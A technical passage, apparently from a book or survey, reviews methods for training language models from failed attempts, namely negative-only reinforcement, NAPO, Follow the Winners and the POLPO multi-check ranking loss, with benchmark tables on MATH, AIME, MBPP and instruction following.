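In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves of the update separately. They sampled eight solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained one model only on the incorrect solutions, to make them less likely, and another only on the correct ones. The table gives pass@k, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

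| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone did almost as well as GRPO on the first attempt and better over 256 attempts. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the results in the last column are one to four problems apart. The fall from 96.9 to 91.2 on MATH after training on correct solutions is less likely to be noise. That model produced its most likely solutions even more often and stopped producing some of the alternatives.

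The mechanism is the squeezing effect, which is less harmful here than in DPO on a fixed dataset. Training lowers the probability of a token the model has just sampled, so that token was usually already fairly likely, and the probability it loses tends to go to other plausible steps. The updates also stop once the model stops making the mistake.

This only helps if the plausible alternatives are good. The starting model already solved 63 per cent of the MATH problems on its first attempt, and Zhu, Xia and colleagues limit their recommendation to models with strong prior knowledge. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later trained the same model on harder problems, with an initial success rate below 20 per cent. When they gave correct solutions half weight, its first-attempt score on AIME 2025 was 2.5 per cent, compared with 3.1 before training and 13.5 with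 GRPO.

### When every sample fails

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from problems where every response in the group is wrong, although these are the problems on which it most needs to improve. Zhu, Liu and colleagues propose NAPO, which uses ordinary GRPO when at least one response is correct and gives the wrong responses different weights when none is.

The weights depend on how uncertain the model was early in each response. At every token, NAPO computes the model's effective number of possible continuations. It divides the average over the first fifth of the response by the average over the whole response, then rescales these ratios within the group. The failed response with the highest ratio gets an advantage of −1, and the one with the lowest gets zero.

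The justification uses Fisher information, which also appears in MASS-DPO's selection rule. For a single token, the relevant quantity is one minus the sum of squared probabilities. It is 0.75 for four equally likely tokens and 0.18 for two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Training therefore changes the model's behaviour more easily where the model was uncertain. Consistent with this, failed attempts on problems that the model soon learned to solve had shown more early uncertainty than those on problems that stayed unsolved.

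NAPO raised pass@256 from 70.0 to 80.0 on AIME 2024, or three more problems out of 30, and from 46.7 to 53.3 on AIME 2025, or two more. First-attempt scores rose slightly on AIME 2024 and fell slightly on AIME 2025. Results with a Llama model were mixed. The extra calculation took about 0.03 per cent of each training step.

The most informative comparison gave every response in an all-wrong group the same advantage of −0.1. The resulting model's first-attempt score on AIME 2024 was 20 points below NAPO's. In the main results, NAPO scored about 30, GRPO 28 and the untrained model 9, so the uniform penalty seems to have cancelled most of GRPO's usual gain. A uniform advantage of −1 also did badly. Adding rejected responses without a preferred one can therefore do harm, and the choice of which responses to penalize matters a lot. But neither control matched the average strength of NAPO's penalties,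 and randomly shuffling NAPO's weights within each group would test the uncertainty measure more directly.

Failures can also be useful without training the model to make them less likely. *Follow the Winners* keeps past attempts in ordinary computer memory, draws small batches from them and trains the model to imitate only the best. This suits tasks such as work on a live computer system, where an agent can't return to the same starting point eight times. On a question-answering test with a search tool, training on the best of four gave 35.5 per cent accuracy, while an earlier paper reported 33.6 for GRPO and 32.5 for PPO. de Vries and colleagues describe their result as matching both baselines within noise. When they kept the best three of five on a puzzle game, training collapsed because the model was trained to imitate failures whenever a batch had fewer than three successes.

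### Several checks instead of one score

Yamashita and colleagues bring failure types into reinforcement learning by keeping the results of several checks separate. Their method, POLPO, ranks one response above another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. Otherwise, it leaves the two unordered. The loss is the negative log of the total Plackett-Luce probability of all rankings consistent with these comparisons.

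Suppose separate checks cover fabrication, logic, safety and refusal in the mould example. The good answer passes all four and each bad answer fails a different one. The good answer then ranks above the bad ones, but the bad ones aren't ranked against each other, so POLPO becomes the one-versus-many softmax loss. If the group contains only the four bad answers, none ranks above another and the model learns nothing from it.

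In the main experiments, POLPO and GRPO used the same checks, and the coding models trained on eight fresh responses per prompt. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which a response passed every check, averaged over three training runs. The coding columns use MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and the last column uses IFM5, a test of instructions with up to five constraints.

| Training | Coding, 0.6-billion-parameter model | Coding, 4-billion-parameter model | Instructions, 4-billion-parameter model |
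|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward only for passing everything | 41.5 | 66.5 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, reward for the share of checks passed | 42.5 | 66.6 | 57.1 |
| DPO on all ordered pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 61.0 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 61.3 |

On instruction following, training on ordinary DPO pairs worked nearly as well as the joint loss, so most of the gain over GRPO came from comparing responses check by check. On coding, the same pairs did worse than GRPO, and the joint loss beat GRPO by only one or two points. Here too, the advantage of a joint loss over separate pairs varies with the task.

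A smaller experiment comes close to measuring coverage. A simple program generator had to learn to label multiples of 3, multiples of 11 and multiples of both, and each of 60 inputs was a separate check. After 153,600 sampled programs, the generator trained using GRPO, with the share of checks passed as the reward, passed 98 per cent of them on average. But it had a 0.03 per cent chance of correctly handling 33, the only input that is a multiple of both. With POLPO, the chance was 99.3 per cent. The generator wasn't a language model and had only a few slots to fill, but the result shows that a reward based on an average can leave one failure almost untouched even when comparisons between separate checks would fix it.
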